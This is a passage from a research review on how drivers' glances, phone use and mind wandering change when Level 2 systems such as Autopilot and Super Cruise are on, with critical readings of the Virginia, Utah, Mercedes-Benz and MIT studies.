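*How Do Drivers Self-Regulate their Secondary Task Engagements?* (Ebel, Berger and colleagues, 2022) cites a 425% rise in the proportion of these long glances from the same research. That is a 5.25-fold increase, so the proportion in manual driving must have been about 4%, compared with 22% under automation. The average glance grew by only 0.3 seconds, so automation seems to have affected the number of long glances far more than the length of a typical one.

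One weakness of this design is that drivers switch Autopilot off for a reason, such as an approaching exit. They are likely to watch the road closely just after taking over, which would make ordinary manual driving look more attentive than it is. They may also start watching more closely just before they switch it off, which would make driving with Autopilot look more attentive than it is. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

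*Visual attention and steering wheel control* reports that, among 16 Tesla owners, the proportion of glances going down or to the centre screen rose above 18% immediately after the driver switched Autopilot on. Boredom would take longer to set in, so the immediate rise better fits drivers who switch the system on because they want to look at something else, or who already know from experience that they can.

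### Studies that found less of a difference

Shutko, Osafo-Yeboah and colleagues (2018), in *Driver Behavior While Operating Partially Automated Systems*, recorded 16 Tesla owners for three days each. All of them used Autopilot daily, and they kept their eyes on the road 89% of the time with it on, according to *Assessing the Impact of Driver Assistance Technology* (Lennox, Scully and colleagues, 2024), a review from the engineering consultancy Exponent. Lennox and colleagues take this as evidence that glances under Level 2 can be much like those in manual driving.

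The result is less reassuring than it sounds. Shutko and colleagues compared the owners' off-road glances with those of people tuning a radio while driving manually, who are a poor stand-in for undistracted drivers. They also found the owners' glances "substantially more variable". Even if the average glance lengths were similar, a few very long glances by the owners could explain the greater variation.

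The Virginia study by Noble and colleagues shows the same pattern. They used 148 samples of driving by 19 people to compare periods when the assistance was on with periods when it was available but off. Drivers looked away more often and for longer with Level 2 on, but Ebel and colleagues report that the mean length of an off-road glance did not differ significantly. With so few drivers, a modest change in the mean could easily have gone undetected.

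### Touchscreen glances in production cars

Ebel and colleagues analysed a much larger set of glances, recorded in the Mercedes-Benz test fleet from October 2021 to January 2022, along with what drivers were doing at the time. They grouped touches on the centre screen into sequences, starting a new one after ten seconds without a touch, and used the car's eye tracker to time each look at the screen. They discarded sequences in which a passenger's seat belt was fastened, because the passenger might have been tapping the screen. That left 10,139 sequences from 2,755 trips: 8,655 in manual driving, 770 with adaptive cruise control alone, and 714 with both adaptive cruise control and lane centering.

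The average look at the screen was 12% longer with adaptive cruise control than in manual driving, and 20% longer with both systems on. The odds that a sequence included a look of more than two seconds were 2.7 times as high with cruise control and 3.6 times as high with both.

Because long looks at a touchscreen are common, these odds ratios overstate the increase in their probability. Based on the model's coefficients, the probability of at least one long look in a sequence was about 28% in manual driving, 52% with cruise control and 59% with both systems. Drivers at Level 2 were therefore about twice as likely to take a long look as drivers in manual driving, although the odds were 3.6 times as high. Ebel and colleagues compare their increase of 263% with the 425% from the Tesla research, but theirs is an increase in the odds for a whole sequence, while the Tesla figure is for the proportion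 of individual glances. Both studies found an increase, but the sizes are hard to compare.

Some of the increase may also come from the tasks drivers chose. Drivers at Level 2 were more likely to use maps and lists, which require more looking than a volume button does, and longer tasks give more chances for a long glance.

In manual driving, people took shorter looks away from the road as their speed rose, by about 7% between 50 and 100 km/h and 10% above that. Automation weakened this caution. On bends above 100 km/h, the average look was 47% longer with lane centering on than with cruise control alone, which suggests drivers may have been relying on the car to handle the bend. Some of these combinations of conditions had only 30 to 50 sequences, so the exact percentage is unreliable. The drivers were all company employees with special training, and may have trusted the systems more than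 most owners would.

Ebel and colleagues argue that limits on glances should vary with the level of automation rather than being fixed, as NHTSA's are. They say this assumes that drivers kept the driving about equally safe in every mode. That is a strong assumption because drivers can learn from experience how well the automation usually works, but they get very little practice with the rare cases when it doesn't.

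### What happens when Super Cruise hands back control

The Tesla drivers in the MIT research chose when to take over. In *Driver response and recovery following automation initiated disengagement in real-world hands-free driving* (2023), Gershon, Mehler and Reimer studied what happens when the automation switches itself off. They lent each of 14 drivers a Cadillac CT6 with Super Cruise for a month. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped motorways and uses a camera to check that they are facing the road.

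The drivers covered 5,514 miles with the system on, and it disengaged by itself 265 times, about once every 21 miles. One driver had 52 of these disengagements and at least one had none. The researchers could clearly see both the driver's eyes and hands in 187 of them, and coded the video frame by frame for ten seconds before and after each one.

Drivers looked at the road less when the car asked them to take over. The median share of glances on the road fell from 0.91 before a disengagement to 0.69 after it, while the median share on the instrument panel rose from 0.14 to 0.25. Drivers took an average of 6.1 seconds to begin returning to their earlier glance pattern, and a car at 70 mph travels more than 600 feet in that time.

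The most likely explanation is that drivers were trying to find out what had happened. In 89% of cases, Super Cruise stopped steering but left adaptive cruise control running, and in the rest it switched off altogether. Drivers have to look at the instrument panel to learn which has happened. *Drivers' Response to Automation Initiated Disengagement in Real-World Hands-Free Driving*, the conference version of the study, reports two changes that fit this explanation. Looks from the panel back to the road more than tripled, from 156 to 503, as drivers checked one and then the other. Looks from the road down to the lap or the centre screen fell from 99 to 54, so drivers were also putting aside whatever else they had been doing.

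Checking whether the car is still steering is part of supervising it, and these looks at the panel were short, averaging 0.84 seconds. But drivers also watched the road for shorter stretches. Their longer looks at the road (the 85th percentile) lasted 6.6 seconds before a disengagement and only 1.8 seconds afterwards. They were behaving more like the invented driver Anna than Ben, which is safer for a given total time looking away. However, if the system disengaged because of something in the road, this is when the driver most needs to see it.

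Drivers returned their hands to the wheel faster than they returned their eyes to the road. They had both hands off the wheel 78% of the time before a disengagement, but within about 1.5 seconds most had at least one hand on it. Drivers who started hands-free took 2.4 seconds to resume steering, compared with 1.8 seconds for those already holding the wheel. Super Cruise keeps centering the car until the driver steers, which makes this delay less alarming.

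Encountering a system's limits may lead drivers to look at the instrument panel more. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (2026) reports an experiment in which 45 people made repeated drives with partial automation, and only some of them encountered the system's limits. Both groups looked away from the road around 20% of the time, but those who had encountered the limits spent more of their time looking at the instrument panel. A display that drivers could read without looking down might reduce these glances.

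### Whether a camera keeps eyes on the road

A sensor in the steering wheel can detect a hand but not where the driver is looking, so Ben could look away for six seconds at a time with one hand on the wheel and never trigger it. A camera can detect those looks. By that reasoning, hands-free systems with cameras should keep drivers' eyes on the road better than systems that only check for hands. In the owner survey described in IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, the Tesla and Nissan systems required hands on the wheel, while those from Ford and General Motors allowed hands-free driving in some conditions.

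The glance data offer only weak evidence that Super Cruise's driver-monitoring camera keeps drivers' eyes on the road. In the five seconds before a disengagement, 83% of glances in the Super Cruise study were on the road, compared with the 64% that Morando and colleagues recorded for Autopilot. But Shutko and colleagues recorded 89% for Autopilot, so the two Autopilot studies differ by 25 percentage points, more than the 19 points between Super Cruise and Morando's result. The drivers also differed in experience. The Cadillac drivers had borrowed their cars from a university, which had trained them for an hour and a half, whereas Shutko's drivers owned their Teslas and used Autopilot daily.

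There is better evidence that holding the wheel does not keep a driver's eyes on the road. Shutko and colleagues found that their drivers fell into two groups, those who mostly held the wheel with Autopilot on and those who mostly did not, and that where drivers looked was unrelated to where their hands were. The 0.6-second difference with Super Cruise suggests that requiring hands on the wheel may still save some time in a takeover. To find out what the camera adds, researchers would need the same people to drive the same roads with each kind of monitoring, and would need to compare their longest glances as well as their average glances.

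## Phone use and other secondary tasks with automation on

Researchers cannot tell what a driver was doing just from a record that the driver looked down for three seconds. A driver can look at a phone without touching it, hold it without looking at it, type on it or talk on it. Automation could easily increase one of these and leave the others unchanged.

Researchers group secondary tasks in different ways. Dunn, Dingus and Soccolich (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Technology*, a Virginia Tech study for the AAA Foundation, sorted tasks by what they demand of the driver. They classed holding a phone as "manual", like smoking; texting as "visual-manual", like adjusting the heating; and a hands-free call as "cognitive", like chatting to a passenger. They coded glances at a phone separately, as one of the places a driver could look. Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023), in *Driver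 behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, timed texting and phone conversations separately but had no category for simply holding a phone. Klauer and colleagues (2026) measured the share of time drivers spent on phone tasks of all kinds. An overall figure for "secondary tasks" usually combines phone use with many other activities, such as using the radio, so it is a poor guide to how much people text.

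### Car owners and borrowers in Virginia

The 2026 analysis combines four naturalistic datasets. Two cover drivers who had experience with Level 2 systems, one covers drivers who had none, and one covers drivers of Level 0 vehicles. The researchers looked at how often drivers did secondary tasks and how long they spent on each one, as well as the share of time that went on the phone. These measures are related:

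share of time = tasks per hour × average length in seconds / 3,600.

A driver who uses the phone six times an hour for 30 seconds each time spends 5% of the hour on it. Using it 12 times for 30 seconds, or six times for a minute, would double that to 10%. The one-minute uses are probably more dangerous because the driver has longer to lose track of the traffic each time.

Drivers did secondary tasks significantly more often with Level 2 on than when it was available but off, and spent a significantly larger share of their time on them. Drivers without Level 2 experience took longer than experienced drivers over tasks involving the instrument panel or the controls in the centre of the dashboard. This difference may have little to do with automation, because people who are new to Level 2 are often new to the car as well and need longer to find the right button.

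In earlier work at Virginia Tech, Dunn and colleagues studied two groups of drivers around Washington, D.C., and got opposite results. One group was 30 people who drove their own cars, 12 of them Teslas, for about a year each. In a questionnaire at the start, they said they knew and trusted their automation systems. The other group was 120 people who each borrowed one of ten cars for four weeks. They all drove at least 60 miles per weekday. Most had little or no experience with automation, and they got about an hour and a half of training.

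The researchers also sampled the two groups differently. For each ten-second clip of an owner with Level 2 on, they found a clip of the same owner with Level 2 available but off, matched by part of the day, approximate speed, and whether it was a weekday or weekend. The borrowers' clips lasted 15 seconds and were not matched. The researchers required only that the car was going faster than 40 mph on a road with visible lane markings.

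The table compares driving with Level 2 on to driving with it off. Dunn and colleagues report the borrowers' odds ratios for off compared with on, so the table shows their inverses. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| | Owners | Borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| Clips with a secondary task, Level 2 on | 58% | 60% |
| Clips with a secondary task, Level 2 available but off | 47% | 69% |
| Odds ratio for any secondary task | 1.54 (1.03 to 2.30) | 0.72 (0.61 to 0.86) |
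| Odds ratio for a task using the eyes or hands | 1.81 (1.20 to 2.74) | No significant difference |
| Odds ratio for a cognitive task | No significant difference | 0.66 (0.56 to 0.79) |

Owners were about 1.2 times as likely to be doing a secondary task with Level 2 on, a smaller increase than the odds ratio of 1.54 might suggest. The increase came from tasks that used their eyes or hands. Visual-manual tasks, which include texting, appeared in 32% of clips with Level 2 on and 24% with it off. The study had only 200 pairs of clips, so the true increase could be much smaller or larger. Several of the owners' cars also didn't meet SAE International's definition of Level 2, because they steered only when drifting out of their lane. If continuous steering encourages drivers to do other things, the study may have underestimated its effect.

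The borrowers' result is harder to explain, because their only clear reduction was in cognitive tasks, which include hands-free calls and talking to passengers. Dunn and colleagues suggest that the borrowers may not have trusted the automation. But drivers who distrust the car would probably stop texting before they stopped talking, because texting takes their eyes off the road. Perhaps the borrowers used the automation less when they had passengers. The researchers did not match the borrowers' clips, so such a difference could have affected the result.

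Other analyses of the same loans also found little overall effect on riskier tasks. NHTSA's *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions*, the original report on the borrowers, found no relationship between their non-driving tasks and whether they were using the automation. *Exploring Driver Adaptation to Lower Levels of Automation (L2)*, by Klauer, Han and colleagues, covers the 82 borrowers who used Level 2 for more than three hours and counts only "high-risk" tasks, such as texting, that earlier research on manual driving had linked to crashes. These tasks became more common as the borrowers gained experience, but only with Level 2 on, so an increase towards the end of the four weeks might not show in the overall average. *Exploring Driver Adaptation to L2 System Features*, by Klauer and Fincannon, reports no significant overall difference for these borrowers, but a clear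 increase in high-risk tasks with Level 2 on among 33 owners.

The Virginia evidence therefore suggests that owners who know these cars well do more secondary tasks with their eyes and hands when the automation is on. It is much weaker evidence that automation has this effect on people in their first few weeks of using it.

### Utah commuters on days without automation

The University of Utah study restricted drivers' choice. Cooper and colleagues recruited 30 people who had never used Level 2 automation and who commuted on an interstate for at least 20 minutes each way. They lent each person a car for six to eight weeks. Nine people drove a Volvo XC90, eight a Tesla Model S, six a Tesla Model 3, six a Nissan Rogue and one a Cadillac CT6. With only one Cadillac driver, the study provides very little evidence about hands-free systems.

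The researchers encouraged the commuters to use the automation on the interstate as often as they felt comfortable. But on one randomly chosen day each week, they told them to leave it off. They then coded the video from that day and from one other day with similar weather, which gave them three kinds of driving to compare:

- automated driving, on days when the commuters could choose (124 hours of video);
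- manual driving by choice, on the same days (about 37 hours);
- manual driving on the days without automation (about 136 hours).

Most naturalistic studies have only the first two. The coders covered the automation icons on the monitor with painter's tape while they coded the driver's behaviour, so that their expectations would not influence the coding. They then removed the tape and recorded whether the automation was on.

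The table shows how automated driving compared with each kind of manual driving.

| Behaviour | Compared with manual driving by choice | Compared with days without automation |
|---|---|---|
| Texting | More | No significant difference |
| Phone conversations | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Watching video | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Listening to the radio | More | More |
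| Visible signs of fatigue | More | No significant difference |
| Fidgeting | More | No significant difference |

Compared with the days without automation, the only significant increase with automation on was in listening to the radio, which Cooper and colleagues do not consider a serious safety concern. If the researchers had used the usual method, they would have concluded that people also text more and get more tired with automation on.

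The researchers also added up the time spent on all the tasks, and the total was higher in automated driving than when drivers chose to drive manually. This total is not very informative, though, because a minute of radio counts as much as a minute of texting. It also leaves out eating and drinking, which the researchers counted as fidgeting, along with reaching for things, touching the face and moving the hands to and from the wheel.

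The commuters fidgeted most on the days without automation and least when they chose to drive manually, so the largest difference was, surprisingly, between two kinds of manual driving. Cooper and colleagues report in their results section that the commuters fidgeted more with the automation on than when they chose to drive manually, but they say the opposite in their discussion. The statistics support the results section. If the commuters had fidgeted least with the automation on, the difference between automated driving and the days without automation should have been the clearest, but it was the weakest of the three comparisons and not statistically significant.

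Coders looking for yawning, heavy eyelids and nodding heads saw no significant increase in fatigue in automated driving compared with the days without automation, which also goes against a common worry. Cooper and colleagues suggest that people switch the automation on in undemanding conditions, when they are already at risk of getting tired. That could also explain why Dunn and colleagues found drowsiness among the Virginia borrowers most often with Level 2 on, in 5.4% of the clips they checked. They judged drowsiness by how much of a minute the driver's eyes were closed. They had no days without automation for comparison, so they could not tell whether the automation made people drowsy or people used it when they were already drowsy.

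The study found no significant difference, but with 30 people it could easily have missed a modest effect. Average texting on days without automation fell between the levels for automated driving and for manual driving by choice, so automation may have increased it slightly. The commuters also knew there was a camera under the rear-view mirror. Still, the study is good evidence against a large increase in texting among new users on a familiar commute.

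### Why drivers might do more with the automation on

Some studies find that drivers use their phones more with automation on, and there are at least three possible explanations. Automation may free up attention, so drivers do things they would not do while driving manually. Drivers may switch the automation on because they want to use the phone. Or they may tend to do both when the driving is easy, without either causing the other.

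| Explanation | Same road and traffic, automation on or off | Whole days, automation allowed or not |
|---|---|---|
| Automation frees attention | More phone use with it on | More phone use on days when drivers can use it |
| Drivers switch it on to use the phone | More phone use with it on, often starting soon after | Similar totals, unless drivers would otherwise have put the phone off |
| Driving is easy anyway | No difference | No difference |

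There is good evidence that easy driving explains some of the extra phone use. Cooper and colleagues found that people used the automation less as the number of adverse conditions, such as heavy traffic, bad weather and roadworks, increased. Both Virginia groups mostly used it when traffic was flowing freely or steadily. Drivers can be selective. On trips that included some Level 2 driving, drivers in Perez and colleagues' study had the automation on for only about 32% of the time. If drivers also leave their messages for easy stretches, phone use and automation use will be correlated even if neither affects the other.

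Comparing with periods when Level 2 was available but off removes only some of this problem. Matching clips by speed and time of day removes a little more, but two clips recorded at 65 mph on weekday mornings can still come from very different traffic.

Easy driving conditions may not fully explain why the owners did more secondary tasks with automation on. People presumably choose quiet roads for cruise control too, yet owners did secondary tasks in 52% of clips with adaptive cruise control alone on and 53% with it available but off. Secondary tasks clearly increased only when owners used cruise control and steering assistance together. This suggests that having the car steer as well plays a role, though with 133 pairs of clips the researchers could have missed a moderate effect of cruise control alone. In the Mercedes-Benz touchscreen data, drivers did take longer glances at the screen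 when using only cruise control.

The best test of whether automation adds to phone use is to compare whole days. Suppose, to invent some figures, that commuters text for 6% of their automated driving and 2% of the manual driving they do by choice. In the Utah study, about 77% of the driving on days when people could choose was automated, so they would text for about 5% of those days overall:

0.77 × 6% + 0.23 × 2% ≈ 5%.

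If they also texted 5% of the time on days without automation, automation would have changed when they texted but not how much. A study that compared only automated and manual stretches would still report that automation tripled texting.

Cooper and colleagues compared the automated stretches with the whole interstate commute on days without automation, including the difficult parts where people would probably have driven manually anyway. If people text less in difficult conditions, including those parts should have lowered the texting rate on days without automation and made automated driving look worse by comparison. The lack of a significant increase in texting is therefore somewhat stronger evidence than it first appears.

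Whole-day totals are much less useful for finding out whether people switch the automation on in order to use the phone. A driver who waits until the car is steering to answer a message texts just as much over the day as one who answers straight away. To detect this, researchers need to know the order of events. They could check on video whether the driver was already reaching for the phone when the automation came on. Tesla owners' downward glances rose immediately after they switched Autopilot on, which fits the idea that they did so to use the phone, but they may have been looking at the centre screen instead.

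The Virginia Tech project for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety follows each driver for up to 18 months, so it should be able to examine the order of events on a larger scale. Phone logs would also help, because drivers don't choose when messages arrive. If drivers replied sooner when the automation was already on, in similar traffic, this could not be simply because they had switched it on to reply.

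Wanting to use the phone and having attention to spare also overlap somewhat as explanations. Someone who switches Autopilot on to write a message that would otherwise have waited until they got home is texting because of the automation, even though the wish to text came first. For safety, whether the message would have waited matters more than which explanation is correct. None of these studies can determine that for experienced owners, because the only one that withheld automation on random days recruited beginners.

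### What owners say they do

*Partial Automation Prompts Multitasking in Early Adopters* (Automotive Fleet, 2022) describes an IIHS survey of about 600 people who regularly used partial automation in their Cadillac, Tesla, Nissan or Infiniti. Among users of Cadillac's Super Cruise, 53% said they were comfortable treating the car as fully self-driving, compared with 42% for Tesla's Autopilot and 12% for ProPILOT Assist, the Nissan and Infiniti system.

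Super Cruise and Autopilot users were more likely than ProPILOT users to say that they did things that took their hands off the wheel or their eyes off the road, and that the automation let them do non-driving activities better and more often. Super Cruise users were the most likely to say that something they considered unsafe with the system off was safe with it on.

The gap between ProPILOT and the other two systems is too large to be due to chance in who answered the survey. The gap between Super Cruise and Autopilot is less certain. If the 600 owners were split evenly into groups of 200, a difference of 11 percentage points would be only slightly larger than chance could easily produce.

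The survey cannot show why the groups differed. Super Cruise is designed for hands-free driving, so some owners who reported taking their hands off the wheel were using it as intended. Its television advertisements showed drivers clapping along to a song. IIHS's researchers think both design and marketing contributed. The groups may also have differed before they bought their cars, because someone keen to hand over the driving may choose a Tesla or a Cadillac for that reason.

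Drivers' attitudes also may not match their behavior. A person could be comfortable treating a car as self-driving and still watch the road, or could text despite knowing that it is dangerous. Owners can be wrong about their own cars as well. About 40% of Autopilot and Super Cruise users said their system had at some point switched off and refused to restart, but some of them had confused a temporary suspension with a lockout.

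The Utah project surveyed the same 30 commuters it filmed, so what they said can be compared with what they did. According to Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior*, the commuters reported doing more activities unrelated to driving when the automation was on. The video showed more of these activities with automation on than during the manual driving they did by choice, but mostly not more than on the days without automation. The commuters may have remembered accurately that they texted on the automated stretches without considering that they might have texted there anyway, since people are much less able to report what they would have done without automation than what they did.

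Surveys are better at measuring beliefs, such as trust, but it is not clear how much those beliefs affect behaviour. The UK government's evidence review, *Understanding human factors in advanced driver assistance systems*, links too much trust in a system with misuse, including phone use. In the Utah project, however, the commuters' trust in the automation did not appear to influence how much attention they reported paying to the road. Trust may matter less than the review implies, or 30 people may have been too few to detect its effect.

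## Mind wandering while watching an automated car drive

Cabin video can't record a driver's thoughts, so researchers need other methods to study mind wandering. Most of the evidence comes from simulators and laboratories, and much of it concerns people who were driving manually or supervising something other than a car.

### How researchers detect a wandering mind

Researchers usually measure mind wandering in driving experiments with thought probes. A tone sounds at an unpredictable moment, and the driver reports what they were thinking about just before it. If the driver reports thinking about something other than the drive at 40 of 100 probes, the researchers estimate that the driver's mind was wandering 40% of the time.

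In the self-caught method, people report whenever they notice their minds wandering, so the method misses episodes they don't notice. In *Detecting and Quantifying Mind Wandering during Simulated Driving*, Baldwin, Roberts and colleagues (2017) asked drivers who reported mind wandering whether they had been aware of it before the tone. About 35% of the time, they had not.

Probes also have weaknesses. They interrupt the task, which may bring a driver's attention back to it, and the results depend on which answers the researchers offer. In *Are the correlates of mind wandering consistent across younger and older adults?* (2026), participants in some tasks chose from eight kinds of thought, and the researchers counted six of them as mind wandering, but not worrying about one's performance. In another task, participants rated their focus from 0 to 100. Rates from different experiments are therefore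 hard to compare. Some researchers avoid interruptions by asking afterwards. In *Audiovisual messages may improve the processing of traffic information and driver attention*, people estimated after each block of simulated driving what percentage of their thoughts had been unrelated to the driving. But people may not remember thoughts they barely noticed.

Eye trackers and scalp electrodes detect indirect signs of mind wandering, such as smaller pupils, more blinking and changes in brain rhythms. Nazari, Fitzgerald and Kazemi (2025), in *The Relative Accuracy of Different Methods for Measuring Mind Wandering Subtypes*, reviewed 555 studies and concluded that brain recordings are more objective than self-reports but costly and far removed from everyday life. Researchers also usually identify these signs by comparing them with people's answers to probes, so errors in the answers carry over to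 these measures.

Signs of mind wandering can also conflict between studies. Baldwin and colleagues found that alpha waves, a brain rhythm of roughly 8 to 12 cycles per second, were stronger when drivers' minds were wandering. But in an experiment they cite, people counted their breaths with their eyes closed, and their alpha waves were weaker just before they noticed their minds wandering.

### Perceptual decoupling

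The theory of perceptual decoupling holds that when people attend to their own thoughts, they attend less to their surroundings, so the brain processes less of what the eyes and ears take in. If this is right, mind wandering matters for safety because drivers who daydream notice less of what happens on the road.

Baldwin and colleagues tested this by recording the brain's response to each probe tone and sorting the recordings by whether the driver reported mind wandering. The response between 110 and 160 milliseconds after the tone began, when the brain first registers a sound, was about the same in both cases. The response between 200 and 400 milliseconds, when the brain turns its attention to something new, was smaller when the driver's mind had been wandering, so these drivers heard the tone but paid less attention to it.

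This is evidence of weaker processing, but the drivers still noticed the tones well enough to answer. A tone that requires an answer is easier to notice than a pedestrian in dark clothing. The experiment had no roadside hazards, so it can't show how often a driver whose mind was wandering would have missed one.

### Supervising an autopilot that fails rarely or often

Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2018), in *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, tested whether people's minds wander more when they trust the machine they are supervising. Their subjects were 16 volunteers from the French aerospace laboratory where they worked. The volunteers watched a radar-like screen on which an autopilot steered a drone around obstacles. Sixty-seven clusters of obstacles appeared, one every 45 seconds on average, and the autopilot chose which side to pass. If it chose wrongly, the volunteer had to press a button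 to make the drone descend.

Each volunteer did this on two days, for 45 or 50 minutes a day (the paper gives both figures). The autopilot chose wrongly 27 times on one day and five times on the other. About every two minutes, volunteers reported on a second screen whether their attention had been on the task, on something related to it such as their own performance, on something unrelated, or on an outside distraction. They also reported how much they trusted the system and how hard they were working.

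The volunteers rated their trust in the more reliable autopilot at 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.9 for the other. But their minds did not wander significantly more while they supervised it, and their trust ratings did not predict how often their minds wandered. Time had a clearer effect, with unrelated thoughts rising from 30% of answers in the first ten minutes to 47% in the last ten.

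With 16 people, this result rules out only a large effect. Suppose each person answered 25 probes a day and had unrelated thoughts at about 36% of them, close to the average. Chance alone would then make the difference between the two days uncertain by six or seven percentage points in either direction, and people's moods and sleep also vary from day to day. Reliability could have raised wandering from, for example, 33% to 39% without the researchers detecting it. Gouraud and colleagues calculated that they were very unlikely to have missed a link between trust and wandering, but they based the calculation on the same data, a practice they acknowledge others have criticised.

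The range of reliability was also narrow. Even the better autopilot steered towards a collision about once every ten minutes, too often for anyone to trust it much. The volunteers had to click to acknowledge each of its manoeuvres, about once every 22 seconds, which probably kept their minds from drifting too far. They caught 92% of the more reliable autopilot's errors and 87% of the less reliable one's (the paper has the two sets of results the wrong way round). If the more reliable autopilot had made them complacent, they should have caught a smaller share of its errors.

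The experiment is therefore modest evidence against the idea that trust makes the mind wander, at least in the first hour of an unfamiliar task. Trust could still affect lapses that people choose. Drivers usually judge whether the car can go unsupervised for a moment before they pick up a phone, whereas their thoughts often drift without any decision.

Mind wandering may depend more on how much the person has to do than on how reliable the system is. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) describes a simulator experiment in which pilots preparing to land were more prone to unrelated thoughts at higher levels of automation, when they did not have to operate the controls. A Level 2 driver on an empty motorway has similarly little to do.

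Mind wandering was associated with lower engagement. When their minds wandered, the drone supervisors reported working less hard, their pupils were slightly smaller, and they blinked more. Gouraud and colleagues take this as a sign of decoupling. But a quiet spell between obstacles could have both made the task feel easy and given people time to daydream, in which case wandering would not be the cause of the lower effort. The experiment provides no evidence that wandering made anyone miss a collision. Only 13 probes per person came within ten seconds of a conflict, and none followed a missed collision.

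### Wandering while driving manually

Drivers' minds often wander even without automation, so a high rate in an automated car means little unless researchers also measure the same people driving manually. Baldwin and colleagues had nine people aged 18 to 29 drive a simulated motorway twice a day for five days. Each 20-minute drive was on a mostly straight road with no traffic and little scenery. Between drives, the participants did a tedious task meant to be about as draining as office work, pressing a button for every digit except 3.

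The drivers reported mind wandering at 70% of the probes. Their minds wandered more on the second drive of each day, but not significantly more as the week went on. Mind wandering may already have been about as frequent as it could be while the drivers still controlled the car. But their alpha waves grew stronger over the five days, so they may have become less attentive in a way their answers did not capture.

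When their minds were wandering, these drivers also made fewer steering corrections and stayed closer to the centre of the lane, perhaps because they had stopped making small adjustments. A system that judged attention by lane keeping could easily have rated them as more attentive. A Level 2 car does the steering itself, so its lane keeping can't show whether the driver's mind is wandering.

Zhang and Kumada (2017), in *Relationship between workload and mind-wandering in simulated driving*, studied whether people's minds wander more when driving is less demanding. Their 40 participants spent 25 minutes following a car that braked about once a minute, and answered a probe about as often. Afterwards they rated how demanding the drive had been. Those who found it more demanding had mind-wandered less (r = −0.46), and differences in reported workload accounted for about a fifth of the variation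 in mind wandering.

This correlation suggests that automation should increase mind wandering if it makes driving less demanding. But Zhang and Kumada compared different people on the same drive and did not vary the workload. Participants also rated the drive only afterward, so those who had spent it daydreaming may have remembered it as easy.

Wandering also increased over the 25 minutes, as it did among the drone supervisors. Zhang and Kumada say that workload increased too, but they inferred this from the drivers' increasingly uneven steering and pedal use rather than asking about workload during the drive. The wandering could just as well have caused that unevenness. Their finding is also hard to reconcile with the steadier steering that Baldwin and colleagues observed. Both wandering and uneven steering may simply increase as people tire.

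*Not all minds wander equally* (Burdett, Charlton and Starkey, 2016) relates drivers' own reports of mind wandering in everyday driving to their traits, their state at the time and the road. Differences between people are a particular problem in small experiments, where two habitual daydreamers in a group of nine can noticeably raise the average. This is a good reason to compare each person's mind wandering with and without automation.

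### Thought probes on a real highway

The Federal Highway Administration's *The Effects of Vehicle Automation on Driver Engagement* (2021) describes an experiment that made this comparison on a public road. Researchers had 48 people drive a 28-mile highway loop in Northern Virginia twice, once with adaptive cruise control and once without. Every 90 to 150 seconds, a sound prompted the drivers to say whether they had just been thinking about driving or something else.

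Cruise control did not increase mind wandering. Women's minds wandered less when it was on, while men's wandered about as much either way. The researchers don't explain this difference, and it may be due to chance because the study had only 21 women and 27 men. With cruise control on, the drivers' skin also showed more of the small electrical changes that accompany alertness.

Two thirds of the drivers were very unfamiliar with this kind of cruise control and may have been watching it closely. The researchers suggest that mind wandering could increase once drivers are used to it. More importantly, the drivers still had to steer, and the constant small corrections this requires may be enough to keep many people's attention on the road.

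No published study appears to have used thought probes with people supervising a Level 2 car on a public road. This is a serious gap, but it would not be hard to fill, since drivers in the Virginia experiment answered probes in real traffic. Until someone runs such a study, researchers have to infer what Level 2 drivers are thinking from less direct measures.

### Brain recordings before and after weeks of practice

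The best of these indirect measures come from the University of Utah, where Strayer and colleagues tested their 30 commuters before and after the six to eight weeks they spent with a Level 2 car. In each session, the commuters drove with and without automation on I-15, a straight, busy interstate, and on I-80, which winds up through mountains.

A device taped to the driver's forearm vibrated every three to five seconds, and the driver responded by pressing a button against the steering wheel. This detection task is based on the idea that people have limited attention, so they respond more slowly the more attention they give to something else. Meanwhile, electrodes recorded alpha waves at the back of the head, which weaken when a person is visually engaged, and theta waves at the front, which strengthen with mental effort.

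The table shows average response times in milliseconds.

| Road and session | Manual | Level 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-15, before practice | 431 | 476 | 45 |
| I-15, after practice | 419 | 439 | 20 |
| I-80, before practice | 435 | 483 | 48 |
| I-80, after practice | 434 | 479 | 45 |

Drivers responded more slowly with the automation on. Strayer and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the drivers were paying more attention to the driving, presumably because supervising an unfamiliar system takes effort. After weeks of practice, the difference had shrunk by more than half on I-15, the easy road, but had hardly changed on I-80, the difficult one. On this interpretation, after practice, drivers paid less attention to supervising the car on I-15 but not on I-80.

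But a slow response shows only that something else, such as the traffic or a daydream, was occupying the driver. If perceptual decoupling is right, drivers whose minds are wandering should also be slow to respond to a vibration on the arm. The slower responses with automation could therefore mean more mind wandering, and the improvement on I-15 could even mean that mind wandering declined with practice.

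The brain recordings give some support to the researchers' interpretation. Baldwin and colleagues found stronger alpha waves during mind wandering, but automation made no significant difference to alpha waves in this study. The measure had some sensitivity, because alpha waves were weaker on the winding I-80 than on I-15, but it could have missed a moderate increase in mind wandering.

The analysis also probably overstates how certain the differences in response times are, especially the change on I-15. It allowed for some people being faster than others, but not for automation or practice affecting some people more than others. The sessions were also poorly suited to daydreaming, because a researcher was in the car and participants had to respond to a vibration every few seconds.

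The commuters' surveys cover conditions closer to ordinary driving. At the end of the study, 69% agreed that their minds tended to wander with the automation on, but they weren't asked the same question about manual driving, so the figure can't show whether automation was responsible. The surveys they filled in every two weeks are more useful because they show change over time. Among the 20 people who completed all four, average trust in the automation rose from 3.25 to 3.75 out of 5, but average agreement that they let their thoughts wander was 3.30 at both the start and the end. These answers do not support the statement in the report's summary that the commuters became increasingly comfortable letting their minds wander.

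As with the drone supervisors, trust increased but mind wandering did not. Neither result is strong, because both groups were small and the commuters rated their own habits, but together they make it less likely that growing trust is a major cause of mind wandering, at least in the first couple of months.

### Weaker responses to sound on a test track

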